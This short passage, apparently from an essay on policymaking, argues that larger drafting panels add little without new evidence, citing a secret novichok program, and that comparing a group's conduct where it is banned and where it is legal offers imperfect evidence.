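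Adding drafters fills gaps in the evidence only if the new drafters bring evidence of their own. The scientists who examined the novichok reports in 2011 were independent experts, but the program was secret, and a larger panel would have read the same contradictory publications. Competing lists can supply evidence that a single list cannot. If one government bans a group and a comparable neighbor does not, officials can compare what the group does in each country. The comparison is imperfect, because the group may behave well where it is legal in order to stay legal.
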